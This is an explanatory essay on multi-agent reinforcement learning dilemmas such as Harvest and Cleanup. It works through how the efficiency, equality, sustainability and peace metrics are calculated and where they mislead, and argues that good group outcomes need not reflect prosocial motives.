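# Efficiency, equality, sustainability and peace in sequential social dilemmas, and what they leave unsaid about motives

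## Harvest, Cleanup and what counts as a motive

A sequential social dilemma is a game played over many time steps in which a group does best if all its members cooperate, but each member can have reason not to. Researchers in multi-agent reinforcement learning, a field in which several programs learn by trial and error in a shared environment, use these games to study how cooperation arises and why it fails. Two of the most common are Harvest and Cleanup, which date from 2017 and 2018. In both, agents move around a small grid and eat apples, and the supply runs out if all they do is eat.

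Suppose a group of trained agents keeps its orchard alive for a whole episode and divides the apples about evenly. The agents may do this because they care how the others fare. Each agent may instead have learned that it eats more in the long run by leaving some apples on the trees, or that its neighbours will knock it out of the game if it takes too many. Or all of them may run the same program, which somebody wrote so that the group would do well. Researchers usually summarise such a group in four numbers (efficiency, equality, sustainability and peace), and the numbers can be good in every one of these cases. To tell the cases apart, we need the rules of the games and a definition of motive that isn't just a description of what the agents did.

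### The two games

*A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (Perolat, Beattie and colleagues, 2017) introduced the game that later papers call Harvest. It models a common-pool resource, such as a fishery, which is hard to fence off and shrinks for everyone when one agent takes from it. An agent eats an apple by stepping onto its tile. Whether a new apple grows there depends on how many apples remain within a radius of two tiles. The probability of regrowth at each time step is 0 with no apples nearby, 0.01 with one or two, 0.05 with three or four, and 0.1 with more than four. If the surroundings stay the same, an emptied tile therefore takes about 10 steps on average to recover in a full patch and about 100 in a thin one. Nothing regrows in a bare patch until the episode ends after 1,000 steps and the map resets, so an agent that eats a patch's last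 apple gains one apple but leaves none there for anyone, including itself, for the rest of the episode.

Cleanup comes from *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018). Apples grow in a field fed by a river some distance away. Waste appears in the river with probability 0.5 at each step until it covers 40% of the water. Apples grow more slowly as waste builds up, and past a threshold they stop growing. Each episode starts just beyond that threshold, so nobody eats until someone leaves the field to clean the river. Cleaning earns no reward, and whoever reaches the resulting apples first gets them. Cooperation in Cleanup therefore requires some agents to work, rather than to hold back as in Harvest.

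Most versions also let agents act against one another, though the method varies. The original Harvest has a time-out beam, which removes the agent it hits for 25 steps. The beam doesn't directly change either agent's reward, but the target misses its chance to eat and the shooter loses a little time chasing and aiming. Hughes and colleagues instead put a fining beam in both games. It reduces the user's reward by 1 and the target's by 50, and the target stays in play. Among later versions, the seven-player Clean Up in *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022), a large suite of multi-agent test games, has a time-out of 50 steps and no fine. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026) describes a Cleanup whose beam both fines the target 50 and removes it for 25 steps. In the Harvest variant of Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *OpenSocialJax*, a hit sends the agent back to a starting point and freezes it for 12 steps.

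The choice of beam matters because a time-out both punishes a harvester and removes it from the orchard, while a fine only punishes. Regrowth also differs between versions. In Hughes and colleagues' Harvest, the regrowth probabilities are 0, 0.005, 0.02 and 0.05 for zero, one, two, and three or more nearby apples, so the thinnest patches recover half as fast as in the original. Results "on Harvest" from two different papers may well come from different dilemmas.

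Reward is the number an agent receives at one time step, usually 1 for an apple. An agent's return is the sum of its rewards over an episode. Its policy is the rule by which it picks an action (move, turn, fire, stand still) from the part of the map it can see. Under independent learning, which both of the original papers use, each agent adjusts its own policy from its own experience and treats the other agents as a changing part of the environment. As Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) point out in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, such agents do not reason about one another's learning. They do take future rewards into account, but at a discount. At the rate Perolat and colleagues used, 0.99 per step, an apple 100 steps away counts for about 0.37 of an apple now. An independent learner can therefore have a reason to spare an apple, but only if it is likely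 to eat what grows back itself.

### When a game is a sequential social dilemma

Leibo and colleagues gave the first formal definition, for two agents, and Hughes and colleagues extended it to any number. It requires a game together with two non-overlapping sets of policies, one labelled cooperative and the other defecting. Let C(x) be the average return of a cooperator when x of the other agents cooperate, and D(x) the average return of a defector in the same company. With N agents, the game is a sequential social dilemma if three conditions hold:

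1. C(N − 1) > D(0). Agents do better when all cooperate than when all defect.
2. C(N − 1) > C(0). A cooperator does better among cooperators than alone among defectors.
3. D(x) > C(x) for small x, which is the fear condition, or for large x, which is the greed condition, or for both.

Fear means that defecting pays when few others cooperate, since a cooperator would only be exploited. Greed means that defecting pays when many others cooperate, since there is then someone to exploit. Either one is enough. (The notation is that of Guo and colleagues. Hughes and colleagues count the cooperators in the whole group and write the exploited cooperator's payoff as R_c(0), which read literally is the average payoff of the cooperators in a group that has none.)

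Three classic two-player games, with the payoffs that Leibo and colleagues list, show how the reasons come apart:

| Game | C(0) | D(0) | C(1) | D(1) | Reason to defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chicken | 1 | 0 | 3 | 4 | Greed |
| Stag Hunt | 0 | 1 | 4 | 3 | Fear |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 | Both |

A Schelling diagram, named after the economist Thomas Schelling, plots C(x) and D(x) against x. At each point, the higher curve shows the better choice for one agent when x of the others cooperate. If the defector's curve is higher at the left end, it indicates fear, and if it is higher at the right end, it indicates greed. If it is higher everywhere, defecting is the better choice whatever the others do, and the only Nash equilibrium (an outcome from which no single agent would want to depart) is that all defect. Many diagrams also plot the average return of the whole group, which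 peaks at the mix of cooperators and defectors that is best for the group.

The two alternatives need not be cooperation and defection in the everyday sense. Perolat and colleagues drew the diagram for agents that use the time-out beam and agents that do not. Late in training, agents that used the beam received more reward at every point on the axis, although the group's average reward was highest when seven agents refrained.

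Drawing the curves requires a set of cooperating policies and a set of defecting ones, and the definition of a cooperator varies between papers. Leibo and colleagues label a policy as cooperative or not according to the behaviour it produces, for instance by setting a threshold on how often an agent fires its beam. *Fairness over Equality* (2026) follows the same approach and defines cooperating in Harvest as not collecting apples where few are left. Hughes and colleagues went further and built the behaviour into the environment. Their cooperators in Harvest were agents that the game physically prevented from gathering apples in sparse areas, and their defectors in Cleanup were agents without the ability to clean. This is a good way to find out whether a game is a dilemma, but the cooperators in such a diagram had no choice about cooperating, so it would be odd to ask about their motives.

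Guo and colleagues started with the motives instead. They told copies of one language model, OpenAI's GPT-6-Luna, either that they cared about the whole group and would give up some of their own apples for it, or that they cared only about their own score. The selfish instructions did not forbid cleaning. Teams of five then played with every number of group-minded agents from none to five. In the Harvest variant, selfish agents earned more however many of their teammates were group-minded, so both fear and greed were present. In the Cleanup variant, only greed was present. A group-minded agent with four selfish teammates earned more than an agent in an all-selfish team, because without cleaning there is almost nothing to eat.

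The experiment used only three random configurations per team, and the roles came from a prompt rather than training, so the exact curves deserve little weight. The ordering at the left end is still easy to believe because it follows from the rules of Cleanup. That ordering makes it hard to infer an agent's character from its conduct, since an agent that cleans the river alone while everyone else waits in the field may be doing the best it can for itself.

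### Reward, goal, behaviour and effect

A motive is what an agent's choices aim at. In these games, the relevant part is whether the agent gives weight to other agents' outcomes for their own sake, not merely as a means to apples. Motives in this sense are easy to confuse with several things that are easier to observe, discussed below in the order they arise.

The training reward is the signal the researcher chose to train the agent on. It may count only the agent's own apples, or it may be other-regarding, meaning that it includes what the other agents earn. *Melting Pot 2.0*, for example, describes "prosocial" variants of its agents that were trained by sharing reward among all players. The learned goal, by contrast, is what the agent's policy actually pursues, including in situations that training did not cover. Shared reward does not guarantee a concern for the group. An agent that receives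 a share of everyone's reward receives it even when it does nothing, which leads to a failure known as the lazy agent problem. An other-regarding reward also need not be kind. Hughes and colleagues tried one that penalises an agent for earning less than the others, which they describe as a simple model of envy. Goals are the right place to look for motives, but unlike rewards, they are not written in the code.

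Behaviour is what the agent does, such as cleaning river tiles. Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025) argue in *SocialJax*, a faster implementation of these games, that return alone does not capture how an agent behaves, so they also count cleaned tiles in Cleanup and remaining apples in Harvest. These counts add detail, but an agent could clean the same number of tiles in pursuit of many different goals. Melting Pot has a bot that cleans whenever at least two other players are cleaning, and to an onlooker it seems to have a sense of fairness. Its designers made bots of this kind by training basic routines on events in the game and linking them with if-then rules, and neither the training nor the rules refer to anyone's welfare.

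The effect is what the behaviour does to the group, and it depends on the other players. In one Melting Pot scenario, three visitors join four bots that clean all the time and rarely eat. The visitors serve the group best by eating and never cleaning. With different partners, the same behaviour would be free-riding. The four group-level numbers measure effects, although peace, which counts time-outs, is the closest to measuring behaviour. Anyone who infers a motive from these numbers has to infer the behaviour first, then the goal, then the motive, and can go wrong at each step.

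One way to define kinds of conduct without looking inside the agent is to ask what it would do if something changed. Take any conduct that helps the group, such as sparing apples or cleaning:

- It is selfish if the agent would stop once the conduct no longer brought it reward of its own.
- It is coerced if the agent would stop once the others could no longer time it out or fine it.
- It is coordinated if it rests on a shared plan, and would stop or cease to work once the partners no longer followed that plan.
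- It is prosocial if the agent would continue at some cost to itself with the private gain, the threat and the plan all gone, for as long as the others still benefited, and would stop when they no longer did.

The last clause is meant to exclude habit. If an agent keeps cleaning the river after all the others have left the game, we can conclude that it has learned to clean, but not whom it cares about.

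These categories overlap. Coerced conduct is in a sense selfish, since the agent avoids a fine to protect its own reward. It is listed separately because the good outcome then depends on somebody continuing to wield the beam. Coercion also differs from removal, since an agent in a time-out is not restraining itself at all. *Gossip Agents* (2026) attributes the sustainability of Harvest to the exclusion of competing agents, not to voluntary restraint. Coordinated conduct can serve any goal. In *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines* (2026), a single Python function controls every agent, and the paper describes the resulting cooperation as "a joint-optimization outcome, not an equilibrium under individual rationality". An agent can also have two sufficient reasons at once. If it both cares about the others and fears the beam, removing the beam will not change its observable behavior, but it would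 be a mistake to conclude that the threat gave it no reason to cooperate.

In one set of Cleanup games run by Guo and colleagues, five different language models each controlled one agent. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 kept cleaning while two of the others almost stopped, and it earned far less than it had in a team of its own copies. Guo and colleagues conclude that cooperating harmed its own interest, but their comparison changes the agent's partners. The relevant comparison for motive is with what it would have earned alongside the same partners if it had stopped cleaning, and the GPT-6-Luna diagram suggests that this could be even less. Its prompt also stated that only the apples it ate itself would count. Its cleaning might have been selfish, prosocial or simply its part in a division of labour.

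The same model's behaviour in Harvest is somewhat better evidence of its motives. It waited for apples to regrow when playing with copies of itself, but stopped doing so among rivals that stripped every patch. A prosocial agent might also have stopped, if sparing apples no longer helped anyone. But in one of its notes to itself, the model wrote "Apples held back mostly go to others", which is a reason to stop only for an agent that does not count the others' apples as a gain. The model was under instructions to maximise its own score, however, and the reason it wrote down may not be what drove its choice.

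## How efficiency, equality, sustainability and peace are calculated

The obvious score for a program that learns alone is the reward it can expect to collect. Perolat and colleagues argued in 2017 that no single number can adequately track the state of a group whose members' interests partly conflict. One agent's return may rise because the whole group is doing well, or because that agent is taking what the others would have eaten. The total can fall even as every agent gets better at finding apples, if together they strip the orchard. Perolat and colleagues therefore introduced four "social outcome metrics" to summarise a group's behaviour and make it easier to analyse.

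The metrics were useful because they showed changes in the group that the individual returns did not. They were not proposed as a test of how cooperative or well-meaning an agent is. Every agent in the original experiments learned only from its own apples, so it was already known what the training rewarded. Later researchers applied the same formulas to games with fines, cleaning costs and apples on a timer, and several of the faults described below come from that reuse.

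In the formulas, N agents play for T time steps, and Rᵢ is the return of agent i. The examples use four agents and a 1,000-step episode.

### Efficiency

Efficiency adds up the agents' returns and divides by the length of the episode:

U = (R₁ + R₂ + … + R_N) / T

If four agents eat 100 apples each over 1,000 steps, U is 400/1,000, or 0.4 apples per step. Perolat and colleagues also describe U in words, once as the sum total of all rewards and once as an average over players. Read literally, those descriptions would give the same group a score of 400 or 100. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* and *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines*, both from 2026, use the version divided by T, but it helps to check the units before comparing efficiency across papers.

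If apples are the only source of reward, U is at least 0, and it is at most N because an agent can step onto only one apple at a time. The practical maximum is usually much lower and depends on the map. It is easy to estimate for Gathering, an older apple-collecting game from Leibo and colleagues' 2017 paper, because apples return on a fixed timer however many the agents take. The version in *Beyond Scalar Rewards* has about 120 apple sites, each of which refills after 25 steps, so a group can eat at most about 4.8 apples per step. The best policy in that paper reached 4.59, roughly 96% of this maximum. Harvest has no such simple maximum because the supply depends on how many apples the agents leave uneaten, so it is hard to judge whether a given U is good without a reference policy for the same map.

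When actions reduce an agent's reward, U no longer measures only the apples collected. In the version of Cleanup used in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, an agent loses 1 point each time it fires the cleaning beam or the penalty beam, and the target of a penalty also loses points. The lowest U in the paper's results is −7.90, meaning that the ten agents together lost 7,900 points. A low U in such a game could come from a poor harvest, excessive cleaning or frequent penalties. Hughes and colleagues partly addressed this problem in Harvest by plotting apple consumption separately from collective return, since a penalty lowers the return without changing the number of apples eaten.

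### Equality

Equality is one minus the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality in incomes:

E = 1 − (Σᵢ Σⱼ |Rᵢ − Rⱼ|) / (2N × Σᵢ Rᵢ)

The numerator is the sum of the gaps between every agent's return and every other agent's, with each pair counted in both directions. Suppose two of four agents have returns of 200 and the other two have returns of zero. Eight of the comparisons show a gap of 200, so the numerator is 1,600. The denominator is 2 × 4 × 400, or 3,200. The Gini coefficient is therefore 0.5, and E, which is 1 minus the coefficient, is also 0.5.

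| Returns of the four agents | U | E |
|---|---|---|
| 100, 100, 100, 100 | 0.4 | 1 |
| 200, 200, 0, 0 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| 400, 0, 0, 0 | 0.4 | 0.25 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.004 | 1 |
| 100, 100, 100, −250 | 0.05 | −4.25 |
| 100, 100, 100, −300 | 0 | undefined |
| 100, 100, 100, −350 | −0.05 | 7.75 |
| −100, −100, −100, −100 | −0.4 | 1 |

In the first three rows, U is the same whether four agents share the apples or one takes them all, so efficiency needs a second metric alongside it. The rows also show that E does not reach 0 when one agent takes everything. If no return is negative, its minimum is 1/N, which is 0.25 for four agents and 0.1 for ten. More generally, if k agents share equally and the others get nothing, E is k/N. Multiplying the Gini coefficient by N/(N − 1) before subtracting it from one would make the minimum 0 for every N, which is a sensible correction when comparing groups of different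 sizes.

Equality (E) does not depend on how much there is to share, so four agents that eat one apple each have the same E as four that eat 100 each. In the Cleanup results of *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, a hand-written program that never cleaned, and so let the river fill with waste, had an E of 0.61 and an efficiency (U) of 0.10. The most efficient policy had a U of 2.75 but a slightly lower E of 0.54.

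Luck also affects E more when food is scarce. If four equally capable agents find only one apple, E is 0.25, the same as when one agent monopolizes the apples. Guo and colleagues, who report the Gini coefficient in *OpenSocialJax*, warn that it is less reliable when agents eat few apples. If nobody eats, the formula divides zero by zero. This is a real possibility in Cleanup, where selfish learners often fail to clean. In the Clean Up game of *SocialJax*, Guo and colleagues found that agents trained only on their own reward had a mean return of 0.

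The worst problem arises when returns can be negative. Suppose each of four agents eats 100 apples, and the others fine one of them seven times at 50 a time. (I leave aside the small penalty for issuing a fine, which would not change the pattern.) The fined agent ends on −250, the total is 50, and E is −4.25. With an eighth fine, the total is zero and E is undefined. With a ninth, the total is negative, the fraction changes sign, and E jumps to 7.75, far above the supposed maximum of 1, even though each fine made the agents' circumstances only a little more unequal. Whenever the total is negative, E is at least 1, and it increases as the losses become more uneven.

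*Beyond Scalar Rewards* reports equality as low as −15.9 in Cleanup, for policies that a language model wrote in a single attempt without feedback. Such a value mostly reflects gains and losses that nearly cancelled out, leaving a small total to divide by, so the distribution was not necessarily many times worse than in a run with an E of −1.

The same results are harder to interpret for the Q-learner, a simple program that learns a table of values for its actions. Its mean U in Cleanup was −0.16, and even the top of its range was below zero. The formula gives an E of 1 or more for any episode with a negative total, yet the mean E was 0.20. Perhaps some episodes had positive totals, in which case the mean combines episodes where inequality lowers E with episodes where it raises E. The code may also handle negative totals differently from the printed formula. Either way, I would not use these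 values to rank policies.

Equality can also be perfect when the total is negative. *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines* describes a Cleanup run in which "everyone cleans, nobody eats", with a U of −2.87 and an E of 1.00. The ten agents lost about 287 points each on average. Their losses were almost identical, so the equality score is correct even though the outcome is undesirable.

One possible repair is to compute E separately for gains and losses. Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022) did this in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* for a training reward that favours equal returns, after finding that their formula, too, was problematic for negative values. In the example with seven fines, the apples have an E of 1 and all of the fines fall on one agent, which is much more informative than a single E of −4.25.

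Perolat and colleagues write U, S and P as averages over episodes, but their formula for E has no averaging sign, so it is unclear whether to average E itself or each agent's return. Suppose that in each of four episodes, a different one of four agents takes all 400 apples. Computing E for each episode and then averaging gives 0.25, while averaging each agent's return first gives 1. Guo and colleagues take the first approach in *OpenSocialJax*, where they compute the Gini coefficient within each trial and then average over trials. Both approaches are reasonable, but the first measures equality within each episode and the second measures equality over all the episodes together.

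### Sustainability

Sustainability concerns when agents eat. For each agent, take all the time steps at which it received a positive reward and average them to get tᵢ. Then average over the agents:

S = (t₁ + t₂ + … + t_N) / N

If all four agents eat at a steady rate for the whole episode, S is about 500. If they eat steadily but strip the orchard by step 500, S is about 250. The metric captures this contrast well, and in the original Harvest a sharp fall in S is a good sign that the apples are running out early.

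S can range from 1 to T, but a higher value is not necessarily better. A value above 500 means that agents collected apples later in the episode than they would have at a steady rate. They may have let the orchard fill up first, or taken a long time to find the apples.

S also doesn't depend on how much the agents eat. If each agent eats only one apple, at step 900, S is 900. Every agent has the same weight, however little it ate. Suppose one agent eats 397 apples at an even rate over the first 400 steps, and the other three eat one apple each at the end, at step 1,000. The first agent's average time is 200 and the others' is 1,000, so S is 800. An average over apples instead of agents would be about 206, which is a fairer description of when the group ate.

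Cleanup adds a complication because each episode starts with the river too dirty for apples to grow. Suppose a group cleans the river by step 200, eats steadily until step 800, and then lets the waste build up until apples stop growing for good. Its S is 500, the same as for a group that eats steadily throughout, because the late start offsets the early collapse.

In Gathering, S does not measure depletion, because agents cannot deplete the apples. Each apple returns after 25 steps, regardless of what is left around it. Any agent that keeps eating at a constant rate will have an average time near 500, whether it eats a lot or a little. According to *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, the Q-learner had an S of 508, slightly above the best policy's 503, although its U was only a sixth as high (0.77 against 4.59). A hand-written program that walks to the nearest apple had an S of 490 and a U of 1.29. The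 small differences in S do not show that any of the three managed the apples better.

Some S values in Gathering were nevertheless much lower, down to 180 for policies that the language models wrote without feedback. Some agents may have got no apples. An agent that never receives a positive reward has no average time, and the formula does not cover that case. If the code counts the missing average as zero, S drops in proportion to the number of agents that never ate. The lowest E for the same policies was 0.35. If both lows come from the same run, they would fit a group in which three or four of the ten agents ate steadily and the rest got nothing, since 35% of 500 is 175. This explanation is a guess about the code, but even if it is wrong, the low values cannot come from agents exhausting the apples.

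### Peace

Peace is the average number of agents in play. Over an episode, N agents have N × T agent-steps between them, and the formula subtracts those spent in time-out:

P = (N × T − agent-steps in time-out) / T

With no time-outs, P equals N. If the four agents suffer eight time-outs of 25 steps each, they lose 200 of their 4,000 agent-steps, and P is 3.8. Although this is close to the maximum of 4, an agent is removed every 125 steps on average. The number of removals equals (N − P) × T divided by the length of a time-out, and reporting it would often be clearer than reporting P.

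The length of a time-out varies between games. The same eight hits would give a P of 3.6 with the 50-step time-outs of Melting Pot's Clean Up, and about 3.9 with the 12-step freeze in *OpenSocialJax*. A group can therefore look more peaceful just because its time-outs are shorter. P also depends on group size, but dividing by N corrects for this.

P measures the time agents spend out of the game, not the number of attacks. A shot that misses leaves P unchanged, and so does a single hit in the Gathering of *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, where it takes two hits to remove an agent. The shooter counts as active throughout. P also doesn't distinguish a group in which everyone occasionally fires at everyone else from one in which a single agent does all the shooting.

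P also does not reflect threats that work. Suppose one agent guards a corner of the orchard, and another has learned from earlier episodes that entering it leads to a time-out. The second agent stays away, the first never needs to fire its beam, and P is 4. P would also be 4 if the second agent had no interest in the corner, or if the game had no beam.

P does not measure fines because, in the games of Hughes and colleagues, a fined agent stays in play. P would equal N even if the agents fined one another constantly. Their main results do not include peace. A similar problem arises in *α-fair heterogeneous agent reinforcement learning* (2026), where a hit sends the target to a random starting location. That paper reports the total number of shots instead. This count includes attacks that miss and attacks that do not lead to a time-out, but not threats that never have to be carried out.

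The definition of peace can also be misleading. In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, the language model that writes the policies receives the social metrics and a short definition of each. The definition describes peace as the "absence of aggressive beaming" and refers to agents not involved in attack beam conflicts. But the paper's formula counts agents that are not in time-out, which includes the attackers. A model that relied on the definition could treat a high P as a sign that nobody was fighting, when it only meant that few agents were in time-out.

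### What researchers report now

Many recent papers on these games use only some of the four metrics, or replace them with measures designed for a particular game. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* defines all four but leaves peace out of its main results. *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines* keeps efficiency and equality and adds the return of the worst-off agent.

The worst-off agent's return is a useful addition to U and E, especially where returns can be negative. In Cleanup, policies optimised for total reward had a U of 3.20 and an E of 0.55, and their worst-off agent finished on −211. Policies optimised for the worst-off agent had almost the same U, 3.16, but an E of 0.98 and a minimum return of 290. An E of 0.55 is close to that of the group with returns of 200, 200, 0 and 0, where the poorest agents broke even, so a reader could not tell from U and E alone that an agent in the Cleanup group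 had made a heavy loss.

The counts of remaining apples and cleaned tiles in *SocialJax* are each designed for one game. Guo and colleagues treat higher counts as more cooperative, but they acknowledge that in Harvest, if agents refuse to pick apples, the count stays high while the return suffers. Their own results contain a milder case. In the open version of Harvest, agents trained with the most altruistic setting left about 38 apples and had a return of about 255. Agents trained on a shared reward left only 24 but had a return of about 420. Selfish agents left about one apple and had a return of 67. Leaving some apples is clearly better than stripping the orchard, but past some point, leaving more lowers the return.

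Melting Pot's protocol, as Guo and colleagues describe it, measures how well trained agents generalise to new social partners across a range of test scenarios. The four metrics describe the final state of one group, and they don't show how its members perform with new partners unless someone changes the group and computes them again.

The most direct replacement for sustainability is "orchard lifetime", the step at which an agent eats the last apple. Guo and colleagues' *OpenSocialJax* reports this measure. In the example where four agents strip the orchard at step 500, the lifetime is 500, whereas S is 250 and needs interpretation. Orchard lifetime also avoids the problem of an agent that never eats. In the paper's Harvest variant, no team still had apples at the end of a full 400-step trial, so the measure could separate teams that failed quickly from those that lasted longer.

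The sustainability measure is less useful once groups stop depleting the resource. *α-fair heterogeneous agent reinforcement learning* uses a similar measure, the time to depletion. It reports that this time fell early in training, as the agents learned to harvest efficiently, then rose and levelled off at 500, the end of the episode. At that limit, an orchard full of apples gets the same score as one with a single apple left. Also reporting the number of apples left at the end would distinguish the two.

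For Cleanup, researchers usually count cleaning. *SocialJax* counts the tiles that become clean, while *α-fair heterogeneous agent reinforcement learning* counts cleaning actions, which presumably include those that hit no waste. Neither total shows how many agents did the work. In *OpenSocialJax*, Guo and colleagues therefore calculate an effective number of cleaners. They take each agent's share of the waste tiles that the team cleared, square the shares, add them up, and divide 1 by the sum. The result is 5 if five agents clean equally, 1 if one agent does everything, and 2.5 if one agent does 60% of the work and the other four do 10% each.

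Like E, this number does not depend on the total, so five agents that clear one tile each also score 5. Guo and colleagues found that the effective number of cleaners fell over successive trials for almost every language model they tested. For Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemma 4 31B, total cleaning and returns stayed high, which suggests that the agents were specialising. GPT-6-Sol and several others cleaned less overall and earned less, which looks more like free-riding. The number rose only for Qwen3.5-4B, which seems to have been slow to master the cleaning tools, and Guo and colleagues do not regard the rise as growing cooperation. Interpreting the effective number therefore also requires the total amount of cleaning. Working out how much each agent's cleaning was worth to the group is a separate, harder problem.

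An even simpler option is to report every agent's return, since the groups in these games are small. *Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games via Conflict-Aware Gradient Adjustment* (2025) plots individual returns in Cleanup and Harvest alongside α-fairness, a family of measures that give extra weight to agents with low returns. Anyone with the four returns can calculate the total, the Gini coefficient and the minimum. They can also see who got what, which matters in that paper's Cleanup because two agents always start near the orchard and two near the waste. If one pair ends up with 200 apples each and the other with none, E is 0.5 regardless of which pair got the apples.

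## Good outcomes from unskilled play, removal and punishment

The experiment for which Perolat and colleagues devised the four metrics is still the clearest case of agents scoring well without any goodwill. They trained a group of independent learners on a large open map of Harvest and tracked the metrics throughout training. Efficiency was high at the start, when the agents could barely play, and high again at the end, when they routinely removed one another from the game. It was lowest in between, when they had become good at finding apples and mostly left each other alone.

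### From random play to collapse

The agents learned by deep Q-learning, in which a neural network estimates how much reward each action will lead to. An agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate, but it sometimes acts at random to discover things it would otherwise miss. The share of random actions began at 100% and fell steadily to 10%. Early on, the agents wandered at random and ate whichever apples they stepped on. They ate so slowly that apples stayed plentiful for the whole episode, and efficiency was already close to the highest it reached in training.

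Perolat and colleagues call this phase naïvety. It lasted about 900 episodes, during which the agents learned to head for the denser parts of the orchard. They found no use for the time-out beam and soon stopped firing it, so peace rose. Sustainability slowly fell. The early time-outs may also have protected the orchard. An agent that picks at random among eight actions fires the beam on one step in eight on average, and each hit removes a harvester for 25 steps. It is unclear how much of the early success came from unskilled harvesting and how much from accidental time-outs.

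Around episode 900, the group entered the phase that Perolat and colleagues call tragedy. The agents harvested so quickly that the apples had no time to grow back. Sustainability dropped sharply, and efficiency then fell too. In an episode recorded at the height of this phase, no apples were left by about step 500. At the low point, the group collected less than half as many apples per episode as it had when the agents moved at random.

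Ranking the groups by efficiency and sustainability would make the untrained agents look far more cooperative than the skilled ones, although they were not deliberately holding back. A random agent passes over the last apple in a patch just as often as it does an apple in the middle of a full patch. It would do the same if all the other agents left the game, so concern for them can't be the reason.

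The result also affects how we compare training methods. A method that produces weaker players gets a lower score in most games, but it can get a higher one in Harvest, because weak harvesters leave more apples to regrow. Before we credit a new method with teaching restraint, we should know how a random policy scores on the same map and how fast the trained agents can collect apples when there is no shortage.

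### Recovery through removal

Efficiency and sustainability began to recover around episode 1,500, at the start of a phase that Perolat and colleagues call maturity. The agents had learned that when apples were very scarce, they could benefit by hitting a neighbour with the beam and taking the apples it would have eaten. As training continued, they fired when apples were less and less scarce. Peace fell steadily, while efficiency and sustainability rose until they slightly exceeded their original levels.

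This happens because an agent in time-out cannot eat. Imagine a dense patch of 20 apple tiles where every empty tile still has more than four apples nearby, so it regrows with a probability of 0.1 per step. If one agent eats an apple every step, the patch settles at about 10 empty tiles, which together regrow one apple per step on average. If two agents each eat an apple every step, regrowth could keep up only if all 20 tiles were empty, but a bare patch doesn't regrow. The two agents therefore destroy a patch that could have fed one of them for the whole episode.

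Suppose that one of the two agents is always in time-out. The patch survives and yields about 1,000 apples in 1,000 steps, although neither agent ever spares an apple. Keeping one agent out of play throughout takes 40 hits, each causing a 25-step time-out. Peace is 1 out of a possible 2, and efficiency is about as high as the patch allows.

Perolat and colleagues also trained a group without the beam. Its final sustainability was considerably lower, and its agents often exhausted the apples before the episode ended. The comparison shows that the beam matters but not exactly how, because disabling it takes away both the time-outs and any reason to avoid them. The fall in peace suggests that the beam helped mostly by taking agents out of play. If the agents had mainly learned to avoid each other, time-outs should have become rarer as the orchard recovered, but they became more common. A run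 with fewer agents and no beam would test this more directly. Anyone repeating the original experiment will also have to choose the beam's reach, which Perolat and colleagues give as 10 squares in one place and 20 in another.

The Schelling diagram for agents with and without the beam changed during training. After 500 episodes, each additional agent that gave up the beam lowered the returns of all the others, whether or not they used it. Firing at a neighbour already benefited the rest of the group, presumably because it left fewer agents harvesting.

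By 3,000 episodes, agents always earned higher returns by using the beam, although the group still did best when seven agents refrained. Once more than five agents refrained, each additional one raised the returns of the remaining shooters and lowered those of the agents that refrained. The shooters probably gained because one fewer rival could remove them, and the others probably lost because more harvesters stayed in the orchard.

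Self-interested agents in this game fire more than is good for the group. But a designer who cared only about efficiency would still want some firing, because the mix of policies with the highest total reward includes some agents that keep removing others.

### Territories and walls

In the main experiment, every agent could fire the beam at the others. Perolat and colleagues also ran a version in which only one of the twelve agents had it. That agent took over part of the map, drove the others out, and harvested the area sustainably. It moved around less than the others and collected more apples. The other eleven generally stripped the rest, which made up most of the map.

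The agent with the beam was the only one that looked after its apples, but it was also the only one that could expect to eat what grew back. Its restraint therefore isn't good evidence that it was more responsible than the others. The eleven agents without a beam had the same learning rule and the same kind of reward, but no way to keep others off the apples they spared. A single agent playing alone also learns to harvest sustainably, though it has nobody else to be considerate towards.

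Perolat and colleagues then gave all twelve agents the beam and put them on new maps, where walls divided the apples into regions. The maps differed in how easily an agent could guard a region. To see whether an early lead lasted, they picked the agent that had done best in the first 1,000 episodes and tracked its reward through the rest of training.

| Map | Entrances to each region | What happened to the early leader |
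|---|---|---|
| Equal regions | One | Its advantage faded |
| One region with denser, faster-growing apples | One | Its advantage lasted |
| Equal regions with gaps in the walls | Three | It had no clear advantage |
| No inner walls | Open on all sides | It had no clear advantage |

Equality was lower on the maps where exclusion was easier. The first agent to learn to guard an entrance could take most of the apples for a long time, and on the map with the richer region the others never caught up.

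Three of the four maps had the same number of apples in the same places, and the agents all learned in the same way from their own rewards, so the differences in equality between those three maps came from the walls. An agent that ended up with an average share on the open map had no doorway to guard, and was no fairer than one that monopolised a walled region. It would therefore be a mistake to read equality as a trait of the agents.

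### Learning what the group punishes

In Harvest, the agents fired to get at apples, and any benefit to the orchard was a side effect. Punishment in the usual sense is more selective, because it follows a particular kind of conduct and makes that conduct less attractive in future. Two later studies examined how agents learn to punish this way and to avoid being punished.

Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2022), in *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*, placed agents in a world where some berries are poisonous. The poison takes effect only after a delay, so agents struggle to learn which berry made them ill. Agents did better when eating the poisonous berry was taboo, meaning that others punished it, because the punishment came sooner than the illness. Adding a "silly rule", a taboo against a harmless berry, made agents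 learn both to punish violations and to comply faster and more reliably, and improved outcomes in the middle stages of training.

We can learn more about an agent's motives from the harmless berry than from the poisonous one. Nobody directly benefits when an agent avoids the harmless berry, so the obvious reason to avoid it is the punishment. An agent that avoids both berries may have learned only which ones get it punished. If we saw only how it treats the poisonous berry, we might credit it with foresight about its health or respect for a sensible rule.

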